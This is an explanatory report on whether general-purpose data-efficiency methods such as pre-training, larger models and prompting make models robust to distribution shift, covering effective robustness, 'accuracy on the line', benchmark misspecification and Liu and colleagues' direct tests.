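# Whether general-purpose methods for data efficiency make models robust to distribution shift, and the case for task-specific choices

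## Data efficiency, robustness and why one was expected to bring the other

Machine learning models usually do best on new data that resemble their training examples. Robustness to distribution shift is the degree to which a model stays accurate on data that differ from its training data. Data efficiency is a separate property, measured by how few labelled examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy. Around 2020, several methods began to make models much more data-efficient, and there were reasons to expect these methods to improve robustness too.

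In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained several classifiers to label film reviews as positive or negative. They trained them on SST-2, a set of pithy single sentences from professional critics, and tested them on IMDb, a set of full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. The task was the same and nobody had tampered with the text, so only the source of the reviews changed. An LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word, got 87.5% of new SST-2 sentences right but only 78.0% of the IMDb reviews. BERT Base, a language model that had already learned from a large body of general text, fell from 91.9% to 87.5%. With training on IMDb and testing on SST-2, the LSTM dropped from 89.9% to 63.7% and BERT only from 91.8% to 87.6%.

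### The terms

Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the labelled data that trained or adapted the model, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source. For a classifier trained on SST-2, held-back SST-2 sentences are ID and IMDb reviews are OOD. The difference between the ID and OOD distributions is the distribution shift. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) expresses the basic measurement of robustness as the probability that f(x′) = y′, where the model f is trained on pairs (x, y) from a distribution D and the test pairs (x′, y′) are drawn from another distribution D′. An adversary can construct D′, for instance by swapping characters until the model errs. The work on data efficiency mostly concerns shifts that arise without an adversary, such as when the data come from a new hospital or a new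 kind of writer.

BERT's head start came from pre-training, which is training on large, broad data before the model is trained for any particular task. Fine-tuning then continues training the model's weights on labelled task data. This typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. If one model needs 1,000 labelled reviews to reach 90% on ID data and another needs 200, the second is more data-efficient. Many papers call this "sample efficiency".

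Some ways of cutting that number are general-purpose, meaning that engineers apply them in the same way whatever the task:

- A larger model has more weights, and tends to reach a given accuracy from fewer labelled examples.
- Broader pre-training adds more data, or more varied data, before any task comes up.
- Prompting states the task in the model's input, either with no labelled examples (zero-shot use) or with a few worked ones (in-context learning), and leaves the weights alone.
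- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of weights and freezes the rest; Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, call it the main option for large language models, since most tasks lack the data to tune every weight.

A task-specific choice is a decision about data, training or model based on knowledge of the task and the expected shift. An example would be adding long reviews to the SST-2 training set because the classifier will have to handle them.

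### Three kinds of shift

A model extrapolates when it predicts on inputs of a kind that its labelled training data lack. The SST-2 classifier extrapolates to longer inputs, since its training examples are sentences and IMDb reviews are paragraphs. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use. In iWildCam, a model identifies animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. A standard model's macro F1 score (an average over species that counts rare and common animals equally) fell from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on new ones, where the lighting, angles and vegetation differ. In Camelyon17, a model looks for tumour tissue in microscope slides. Accuracy was 93.2% on slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a hospital outside the training set, with a standard deviation of five or six points between training runs. The main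 cause is probably that hospitals stain their slides differently.

Training data can also contain every group the model will be used on, but in the wrong proportions. Koh and colleagues write the training distribution as a mixture, P = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the data from one domain, such as a region of the world, and q_d is that domain's share. In a pure shift of proportions, only the shares change. This changes average accuracy but not accuracy within each group. One of their models classified land use in satellite images with 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, which had supplied far fewer training images. That model would average 53% on a test set with nine American images for every African one, and 44% on a test set with equal numbers. For a user who only needs to classify African images, its accuracy would be 32.8%.

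Models can also learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but fail or reverse elsewhere. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset around one such correlation. They placed photographs of birds on water or land backgrounds and mostly matched the background to the bird, so that only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image model reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

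The boundaries between types of shift are loose. Waterbirds is formally a shift of proportions, since all four combinations occur in training, but it is kept separate because the model fails by using a feature that has nothing to do with the bird. *OoD-Bench* (2021) similarly distinguishes "diversity shift" (new kinds of input) from "correlation shift" (the same kinds of input, differently correlated) and measures how much of each a dataset contains. Many datasets contain some of both, and even a variant of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, had a non-trivial amount of correlation shift.

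*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, sets out the statistical names for kinds of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but P(y | x), the rule from input to label, stays the same. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but each label's typical inputs stay the same. Under concept shift, the rule itself changes. The move from SST-2 to IMDb is mostly covariate shift, because a favourable review is still favourable when it is long. Waterbirds fits these categories less well, because the probability of "waterbird" given the whole image never changes, but the probability given the background alone does. That change hurts only a model that relies on the background.

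Models that write free text have the same problems. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to create them in training data. One is to put an irrelevant date in 90% of the correct answers, so that a model may learn to treat a date as a sign that an answer is correct. The other is to use only arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 1 and 5, so that the model has to extrapolate to larger numbers.

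### Tasks and datasets that recur

| Task or dataset | What the model has to do | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference, or NLI (SNLI, MultiNLI, MedNLI, HANS) | Decide whether a first sentence (the premise) makes a second (the hypothesis) true, false or neither: entailment, contradiction or neutral | From photo captions to other genres or clinical text; in HANS, shared wording is a misleading clue half of the time |
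| Sentiment analysis (SST-2, IMDb, Amazon reviews) | Label a review positive or negative | From single sentences to full reviews, or from one site to another |
| Extractive question answering (SQuAD, NaturalQuestions, BioASQ) | Find the stretch of a passage that answers a question | From Wikipedia to news, Reddit or biomedical text |
| ImageNet variants | Name the object in a picture | Added noise, newly collected photographs, drawings |
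| iWildCam | Name the species in a wildlife-camera photograph | Cameras outside the training set |
| Camelyon17 | Decide whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour | A hospital outside the training set |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Backgrounds that do not match the bird |

IMDb includes only reviews that scored four or less, or seven or more, out of ten (*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, 2022), so it lacks the lukewarm reviews that a classifier would meet in practice. In Waterbirds, three species are labelled "waterbird" but should be labelled "landbird", according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). Part of a low worst-group score on Waterbirds may therefore reflect wrong labels.

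### Why fewer examples might mean more robustness

The reason for expecting data efficiency and robustness to be linked starts with how people produce labelled data. To make the roughly 550,000 sentence pairs in SNLI, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three hypotheses about each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely not true. Many of the photos show dogs, and an easy way to write something false about a picture of a dog is to mention a cat. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, think this is probably why "cat" became a sign of contradiction. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, counted 49 hypotheses containing the word, of which 84% were labelled "contradiction". The share would be about a third if the word gave no information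 about the label.

Clues like this let a classifier guess many labels without seeing the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Models that do receive the premise seem to use the same clues. DIIN, one of the strongest at the time, scored 93.4% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the pairs it got wrong, though some of that gap may be because the second set is harder. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could still guess the labels from the hypotheses when language models wrote them instead of crowd workers.

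A model can only learn from SNLI that "cat" goes with contradiction if it trains on labelled pairs that contain the word. If one pair in 200 does, fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs gives the model about fifty chances to learn the pattern. A sample of 32 pairs has an 85% chance of not containing the word, and a model used zero-shot has no chance to learn the pattern. If the model trained on 32 pairs still matches the ID accuracy of the one trained on 10,000, its accuracy must come from something else, presumably what it learned about language in pre-training, and that knowledge should still apply to text from another source. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give this reasoning, with the same example, in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* before testing it.

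The argument is reasonable but has some gaps. One is that it concerns spurious correlations and gives little reason to expect better extrapolation. For example, a classifier trained only on short reviews will not classify long ones any better because it was trained on fewer short ones.

Small samples also contain few examples that break a spurious correlation. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that pre-trained models resist spurious correlations because of a small number of these counterexamples in the training data. Where counterexamples were scarce, the pre-trained models did as poorly as models trained from scratch. A random draw of 100 images from Waterbirds would contain only about one waterbird on land.

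A handful of examples can even contain a spurious pattern that the full data lack. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task in which models judge whether a bet was worth taking. Every worked example in the prompt happened to be a good bet that won or a bad bet that lost. Small models answered roughly at random, while larger models could follow the pattern and consistently got the test cases wrong.

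Finally, pre-training data also contain spurious patterns. Brown and colleagues wrote that zero-shot use could avoid spurious correlations unless they are widespread in the pre-training text. Some apparently are, because *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that large language models associate particular sentence structures with particular subject areas, and that these associations persist through many rounds of later training.

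### Two expectations

Some researchers expect general-purpose methods to improve robustness more or less everywhere. Brown and colleagues made an early version of this argument. They argued that the risk of spurious correlations grows with the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of its training data, so fine-tuning a very large model on a small, uniform dataset is risky, and prompting it with few or no examples should be less so. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pre-trained models usually lost less accuracy on OOD data than older models did across seven language datasets. In vision, the zero-shot results of CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and captions, supported the same view.

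This position can also be defended against the objection about extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues observe that the pre-training data of large language models already cover a vast range of situations. Long film reviews are OOD relative to the SST-2 labels, but they are hardly new to a model trained on much of the web. General-purpose methods are also appealing for a practical reason, which is that they need no forecast of the shift. Developers often do not know which shift is coming, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that keeping up with an evolving data distribution is costly.

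The opposing view is that gains in robustness depend on the task and the shift, so the design of a system must too. Liu and colleagues cautiously take this side, writing that even with large multi-purpose models, task-specific decisions "may often be necessary". Koh and colleagues cite evidence that robustness to one shift need not carry over to another. Models that withstand artificial image corruption can still fail on a new dataset, and one method that helped on a standard vision dataset consistently hurt performance on satellite images. The remedy that Sagawa and colleagues studied for Waterbirds requires someone to identify the background as the misleading feature beforehand. People who hold this view can accept that pre-training helps, but they doubt that it helps with every shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pre-trained models, still counts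 distribution shift among the causes of unacceptable errors.

Some of the disagreement is about what a developer needs to know. A method can raise average accuracy over a dozen OOD test sets without improving accuracy on one of them. The average may be enough for someone choosing a model for general use, but a hospital that wants a model to read its own slides needs to know how accurate it is on those slides. Koh and colleagues left open whether one general-purpose training algorithm could do well on all ten of their datasets without accounting for the structure of each shift.

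## How robustness is measured separately from accuracy

People deploying a model care about its OOD accuracy, but OOD accuracy is a poor guide to whether a method makes models robust. Models that are more accurate on ID data are usually more accurate on OOD data too. If a new method raises accuracy on both SST-2 and IMDb, it may simply have produced a better sentiment classifier without making it more robust to the shift between them.

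Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two models. The first drops from 80% accuracy on ID data to 75% on OOD data, and the second drops from 90% to 76%. The second model has higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses only 5. Taori and colleagues want a measure that counts the first model as more robust.

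### Effective and relative robustness

Their solution is to compare each model with what ordinary models of the same ID accuracy achieve. They plotted the ID and OOD accuracy of 78 ImageNet models that had no special training for robustness, and fitted a baseline to them:

β(x) = σ(w · logit(x) + b), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is a model's ID accuracy and β(x) is the OOD accuracy to expect from it. The fit supplies w and b, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the result back into an accuracy. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a straight line can describe the trend without running past those limits. Effective robustness is then the distance from the baseline:

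effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Suppose w = 1 and b = −0.5. The shift then multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. A model with 90% ID accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to about 5.5 to 1, so its baseline is 84.5%. A model with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to about 2.4 to 1, so its baseline is 70.8%. Both models would have an effective robustness of zero, although the first loses 5.5 points and the second loses 9.2. The raw drop from ID to OOD accuracy is not a good measure of robustness either, since it can shrink just because ID accuracy rises.

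Now suppose the model with 80% ID accuracy gets 75% on the OOD data. Its effective robustness is 4.2 points. A model on the baseline with 90% ID accuracy has no effective robustness, but it is still the better choice because it gets 84.5% of the OOD data right.

For this reason Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, which compares a model f′ with the model f from which an intervention produced it:

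relative robustness = OOD accuracy of f′ − OOD accuracy of f

If a training technique turned the 90% model into the 80% model, effective robustness would rise by 4.2 points and relative robustness would be −9.5. Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested image models on two collections of video clips, scoring each model on the frame it did worst on among about twenty neighbouring ones. Models trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. Their average relative robustness, measured on one common architecture, was −8.5 and −0.7. The training narrowed the gap between ordinary and hardest frames partly by making the models worse on ordinary ones.

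BERT and the LSTM are too few models to fit a baseline, but one can assume that w = 1 and choose b so that the curve passes through the LSTM. For training on SST-2 and testing on IMDb, a model with BERT's ID accuracy should then get 85.2%, and BERT got 87.5%. Its better ID accuracy therefore predicts about 7 of the 9.5 points by which it beat the LSTM on IMDb. For training on IMDb and testing on SST-2, the curve gives 68.8% and BERT got 87.6%, so most of its lead is effective robustness. This rough calculation suggests that the same two models can differ mainly in accuracy on one shift and mainly in robustness on another.

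Effective robustness also depends on which models are used to set the baseline. Taori and colleagues note that on other shifts the baseline may have a different shape, or depend on the kind of model as well as its ID accuracy. Some studies draw the baseline through copies of one model trained on different amounts of data. Two papers that both report 5 points of effective robustness may therefore have used different baselines.

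### Accuracy on the line

The baseline is useful because ordinary models lie close to it. In Taori and colleagues' data, ordinary models with equal ID accuracy hardly differed in OOD accuracy. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, the baseline fitted these models almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00 (the share of the variation that the fit accounts for). Older theory doesn't guarantee such a close fit. It bounds the gap between a model's accuracy on two distributions by the distance between them, |acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′), so when the distance is large, models with equal ID accuracy can differ greatly in OOD accuracy.

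Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models and a wider range of shifts. They used the probit scale, which is similar to the logit. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, R² was above 0.99 on several other photo collections. For models tested on satellite images from later years than their training images, it was 0.984. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, fell on the same line as modern neural networks. The fit was looser for wildlife camera images, where R² was 0.88 for models pre-trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

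Miller and colleagues also trained models on random samples of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the full training set. Smaller samples lowered both ID and OOD accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line. On a shift like this, a data-efficient method can be valuable without adding effective robustness. If it reaches 90% ID accuracy with a fifth of the labels and stays on the line, it will have the same OOD accuracy as any other model on the line at 90%.

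Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most methods designed for robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, which are shifts between sets of unmodified images. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, and their gains were small. Of two models trained on the same 300 million Google images, one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points and the other had −0.23.

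Specialised training algorithms had similarly disappointing results in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). The paper introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that each contain several sources of data, and compared nine algorithms under the same conditions. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, did as well as the algorithms designed to work on data from new sources.

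These results favoured general-purpose methods. If OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy on most shifts, and specialised algorithms add nothing, a developer can work on ID accuracy without working on robustness separately. The results also suggested that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. Relying on a spurious correlation raises a model's ID accuracy and should lower its OOD accuracy, so if many models did this to different degrees, OOD accuracy should fall as ID accuracy rises.

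Miller and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether improving in-distribution accuracy was the only way, or the best way, to improve out-of-distribution accuracy. They also reported cases where the linear trend between the two fits poorly, including some kinds of added image noise and Camelyon17. Later work has mostly focused on how to interpret the trend where it does appear.

### When a spurious correlation still helps on the test data

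One explanation is that many OOD test sets do not contain the kind of shift that would expose a spurious correlation. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues make this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025, also presented at ICLR 2026). They call a benchmark misspecified when it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but relying on those correlations does not hurt a model's performance on its OOD data.

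This can happen even when the correlation changes. Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, and the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the animal in 90% of the ID photographs. A model that looks only at the background has an ID accuracy of 90%. Another model looks only at the animal's shape and is right 75% of the time on any data. If the background matches in 80% of the OOD photographs, the background model is still more accurate, by 80% to 75%. The model with the higher ID accuracy also has the higher OOD accuracy, as the line would suggest, and these accuracies don't reveal that it ignores the animal. The shape model is more accurate only when the background matches in fewer than 75% of the photographs.

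*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.) gives theoretical evidence that a benchmark is a reliable proxy when the non-causal correlations reverse in the OOD data, or become weak enough relative to the noise. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited widely used OOD datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that strong positive correlation in most of them.

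That would explain why ordinary training did so well on DomainBed. An algorithm that makes a model ignore the background has no advantage where the background still helps, and may do worse.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case where the distinction matters. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, but many X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If another hospital's X-rays include as many treated patients, a model that looks for tubes will pass an out-of-distribution test there. But it will miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they do not have a tube yet.

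The word "misspecified" can suggest more than the argument supports. Many of these datasets record real changes of place, time or equipment. If spurious correlations seldom reverse under such changes, the line correctly describes what usually happens, and a collection of test sets chosen for having no line would make ID accuracy look less useful than it is. However, the argument does undermine the inference from "robust on these benchmarks" to "robust to spurious correlations". A method could do well on every dataset in a suite without facing a single harmful reversal, in which case its results would not show that it is universally robust.

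### Subsets where better models do worse

A test set may also contain harmful shifts that its average hides. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such shifts with OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with many architectures and settings, and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of a given size on which the correlation between ID accuracy and OOD accuracy was as low as possible.

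Trying every subset would be impossible, so the optimiser gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and minimises

corr(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − total weight)²

where the λ term keeps the total weight close to S. The researchers used 60% of the models to choose the subset and 20% to tune the procedure. They reported correlations only for the remaining 20%, which had played no part in the choice.

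In Terra Incognita, a wildlife camera dataset, the models were trained on photographs from three camera locations and tested on photographs from a fourth. Across all 6,122 test photographs, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.89. On a subset of 1,000, the correlation was −0.77, so models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The subset included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the other photographs tended to show a centred animal in daylight.

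The chest X-ray result covers far more of the data. Models learned from four collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the test X-rays came from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about 77% of it. (The paper's complete list of results has −0.46 for that subset, and −0.83 for one of 50,000.)

For each test set, the table shows the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models influence it less.

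| Test set | Examples | Correlation on all | Subset size | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
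| VLCS (objects in photographs) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (objects in sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The search itself might produce the result, since anyone who looks through thousands of examples for ones that good models get wrong will find some. Testing on separate models rules out the simplest version of this problem, in which the optimiser picks examples that good models missed by chance. But the models in the two groups were often closely related, such as larger and smaller versions of the same network, and could share accidental errors. When the researchers repeated the test with different families of architecture in each group, the negative correlations became weaker but did not disappear.

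They also compared their subsets with two kinds of control subset of the same size. Random subsets behaved like the full data, with correlations of 0.89 for 1,000 Terra Incognita photographs and 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays. Subsets of the examples that most models got wrong usually had correlations near zero. This second control is not very informative for small subsets, because if almost every model fails on every example, there is little variation left to correlate. It is more convincing for large ones. The 55,000 most misclassified X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, so difficulty alone does not explain why the selected 55,000 had a negative correlation.

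The method mostly failed on PACS, which shows that it cannot produce a negative correlation in every dataset. The models learned from photographs, paintings and cartoons and had to recognise objects in sketches. The largest subset that met the threshold had 250 images, or 6% of the data, and its rank correlation was positive.

Some of the other results are also less solid than the headline figures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues state that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, but the rank correlation is positive on the subset of 60,000 for hospital 5, and only −0.22 on the subset of 1,000 Terra Incognita photographs. A correlation also measures how regular a trend is, not how steep, so −0.6 could mean that better models lose ten points on the subset or half a point. Wrong labels could cause a negative trend as well as spurious correlations, because a better model is more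 likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. The abstract of the conference version softens the preprint's claim that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of averaging to "can be".

Even so, the X-ray and CivilComments results are hard to dismiss, since the subsets are about half of the data or more and both kinds of correlation are negative. A method could therefore raise accuracy on a whole OOD test set while lowering it for a large, identifiable group. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that the X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. For most of the other datasets, they could not say what the selected examples had in common, and AI-generated captions and descriptions did not give consistent answers.

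Broad pre-trained models did not show the reversal. When the researchers used image-text models zero-shot, the correlations on the selected subsets stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. The models had not been trained on the task's ID data, so the ID and OOD data may both have been new to them, or they may have seen all of these public datasets in pre-training. In either case the usual split between ID and OOD data does not apply, which makes effective robustness hard to interpret for zero-shot models.

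### Label noise

The training data can also reverse the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained about 400 models to classify satellite images. In 90% of the training images, the type of site was paired with a particular region of the world, which created a spurious correlation. ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated when the labels were clean. The correlation turned negative when the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the models until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones.

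Noisy labels and a spurious correlation between region and label were both necessary. With noisy labels alone, ID and OOD accuracy were almost unrelated. With both present but training stopped before the models had memorised everything, ID and OOD accuracy stayed positively correlated, though more weakly than with clean labels.

A model cannot fit a wrong label using the features that determine the correct answer, so it has to memorise the label using irrelevant ones. This does little harm on ID data, but when the irrelevant features shift, the weights the model gave them start to cause errors.

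Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and choose a class by the sign of the total. Let n be the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses, and let τ and M be the smallest and largest sizes of its weights on them. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, σ how much the shift varies, and C the largest total that the classifier gives any input. If the push is large enough to outweigh C, the probability that the shift flips a positive decision is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

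Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

With the other quantities fixed, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. In a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% wrong labels, the classifier used more of the irrelevant features as the training set grew, while ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell.

Needing fewer labels could plausibly help here, since a model trained on fewer noisy labels has fewer errors to memorise. But it took demanding conditions to remove the positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Half of the satellite labels were open to corruption, far more than in most datasets. In the simulation, the researchers pointed the shift against the weights of the classifier they had just trained, and when they made it nearly perpendicular to those weights, the positive correlation came back. The result shows that better ID accuracy does not always bring better OOD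 accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about how often the relationship fails.

### Which test sets, and which average

Researchers have to choose which OOD data to test on. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues studied this choice for extractive question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025). They ranked models trained on SQuAD by accuracy on five other datasets, and again by how much the models relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer because it is close to words from the question. To measure this reliance, they split the SQuAD test questions into those that a shortcut can solve and those that it cannot, and calculated how much lower accuracy was on the second group.

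If OOD accuracy is a good test of how much models depend on shortcuts, ranking models by either measure should give a similar order. Kendall's τ measures this agreement and is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.81 for OOD accuracy on TriviaQA (0.87 in another of the paper's tables), 0.25 on SearchQA and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions. ID accuracy on SQuAD had a τ of 0.70, much higher than the last two. Choosing the most accurate model on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could mean choosing one that depended on shortcuts 23% more than the most robust model did.

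Part of the reason seems to be that the datasets share shortcuts. When a shortcut did not work, a model trained on SQuAD lost 3.2% of its accuracy on average, while the same model lost 15.3% when trained on TriviaQA and 16.2% when trained on SearchQA. A shortcut learned from SQuAD may therefore also give correct answers on an OOD dataset, like the background in the example of the cows and camels. The study covers only shortcuts that researchers already knew about, and it measures them on SQuAD questions, which may make SQuAD accuracy look like a better predictor than it is. Still, two research groups could test the same method on different question-answering datasets and reach opposite conclusions about its robustness.

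Some algorithms try to estimate a model's accuracy on a new source when developers have plenty of data from it but no labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current algorithms fail on datasets where the groups differ through a strong spurious correlation, which is the kind of shift a developer would most want to know about. On PACS, split by type of object so that no such correlation was present, five of these algorithms worked reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

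Claims of general robustness often rest on an average over several datasets, and Stanford HAI warns that such averages can hide important variation. A method that adds 3 points of effective robustness on each of nine test sets and loses 12 on a tenth has an average gain of 1.5 points. Results can also vary widely between shifts when all of them are positive. The model trained on 300 million Google images gained 1.1 points on a new dataset, and its effective robustness was 2.4 and 7.4 points on the two collections of video clips.

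An average also depends on which datasets it includes. If spurious correlations still help on eight of ten test sets, the average mostly reflects those eight, and protecting against harmful reversals will raise it only slightly. The lowest result is more informative than the mean for judging whether a method is universally robust, provided that some of the datasets contain a shift that could have done harm.

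## Direct tests of whether data-efficient models are more robust

If the argument about the word "cat" is right, then of two models with the same ID accuracy, the one that needed fewer labelled examples should have higher OOD accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on three language tasks. It held for some combinations of method and task but not others, and on one pair of datasets the more data-efficient models were less robust.

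### Comparing models at equal ID accuracy

The study covers 14 datasets: three for NLI, three for sentiment analysis and eight for extractive question answering. Four of the question-answering datasets were built with the same procedure as SQuAD, using new passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews. For each task, Liu and colleagues trained models on two or three of the datasets and tested them on the others. They used HANS as an extra check on whether NLI models relied on words shared between the premise and hypothesis.

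They compared three ways of making a model more data-efficient, changing only one thing at a time:

- **Prompts.** Standard fine-tuning puts a new, untrained classification layer on top of BERT. Prompt-based fine-tuning turns the task into a sentence with a gap, so that BERT can use the gap-filling skill it learned in pre-training. Liu and colleagues also used prompts zero-shot, with BERT and with text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3.
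- **Model size.** They fine-tuned five BERT models, from Tiny, which has 2 layers, to Large, which has 24.
- **Pre-training data.** They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that had learned from 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Training two different models to exactly the same ID accuracy is hard, so Liu and colleagues trained each model on samples of different sizes, which for MultiNLI ranged from about ten examples to around 100,000. They then interpolated between the results to estimate how many examples each model needs to reach a given ID accuracy, and what its OOD accuracy is at that level.

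Here is an example with invented numbers. Model A gets 80% on ID data and 70% on OOD data after 1,000 examples, and 84% and 74% after 4,000. Model B gets 81% and 70% after 250 examples, and 83% and 72% after 1,000. With 1,000 examples each, B is more accurate on both kinds of data. But at an ID accuracy of 82%, halfway between each model's two measurements, A has an OOD accuracy of 72% and B has 71%. Interpolating the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, we find that A needs about 2,000 to reach that ID accuracy and B about 500. B is therefore four times as data-efficient as A but one point less robust.

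The best learning rate and batch size depend on the amount of data, so a model with settings chosen for a full dataset might do badly on 100 examples for reasons mostly unrelated to data efficiency. Liu and colleagues retuned these settings for every model and sample size, and kept the version with the highest ID accuracy. They made this choice without OOD data, as a developer who can't see the shift in advance would have to.

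Interpolation only works over the range of ID accuracies that both models reach. This limits comparisons between very weak and very strong models.

### Results on the three tasks

The table shows how each method changed average robustness, meaning the average score over the OOD test sets at equal ID performance.

| Method | NLI | Sentiment analysis | Extractive question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
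| Prompt-based instead of standard fine-tuning | Better with few examples; no gain from about 1,000 | Better with few examples; no gain from about 130 | Not tested |
| Larger BERT model | Little change | Much better | Little change |
| More pre-training data for RoBERTa | Better | Better | Little change |

Larger models and more pre-training data improved data efficiency on all three tasks. Prompts improved it on both tasks where Liu and colleagues tried them, as long as training examples were scarce. Average robustness improved in five of the eight combinations of method and task and stayed about the same in the other three.

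The results for prompts fit the original argument fairly well. When there are few examples, a prompt lets the model rely on its pre-training, while standard fine-tuning has to train the new layer from scratch. As the number of examples grows, the advantages in data efficiency and robustness disappear together. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) reports a similar link for deliberate edits to the text rather than natural shifts. On a news classification task, prompt-based tuning needed 5% of the examples to become about as robust as a standard model trained on all of them.

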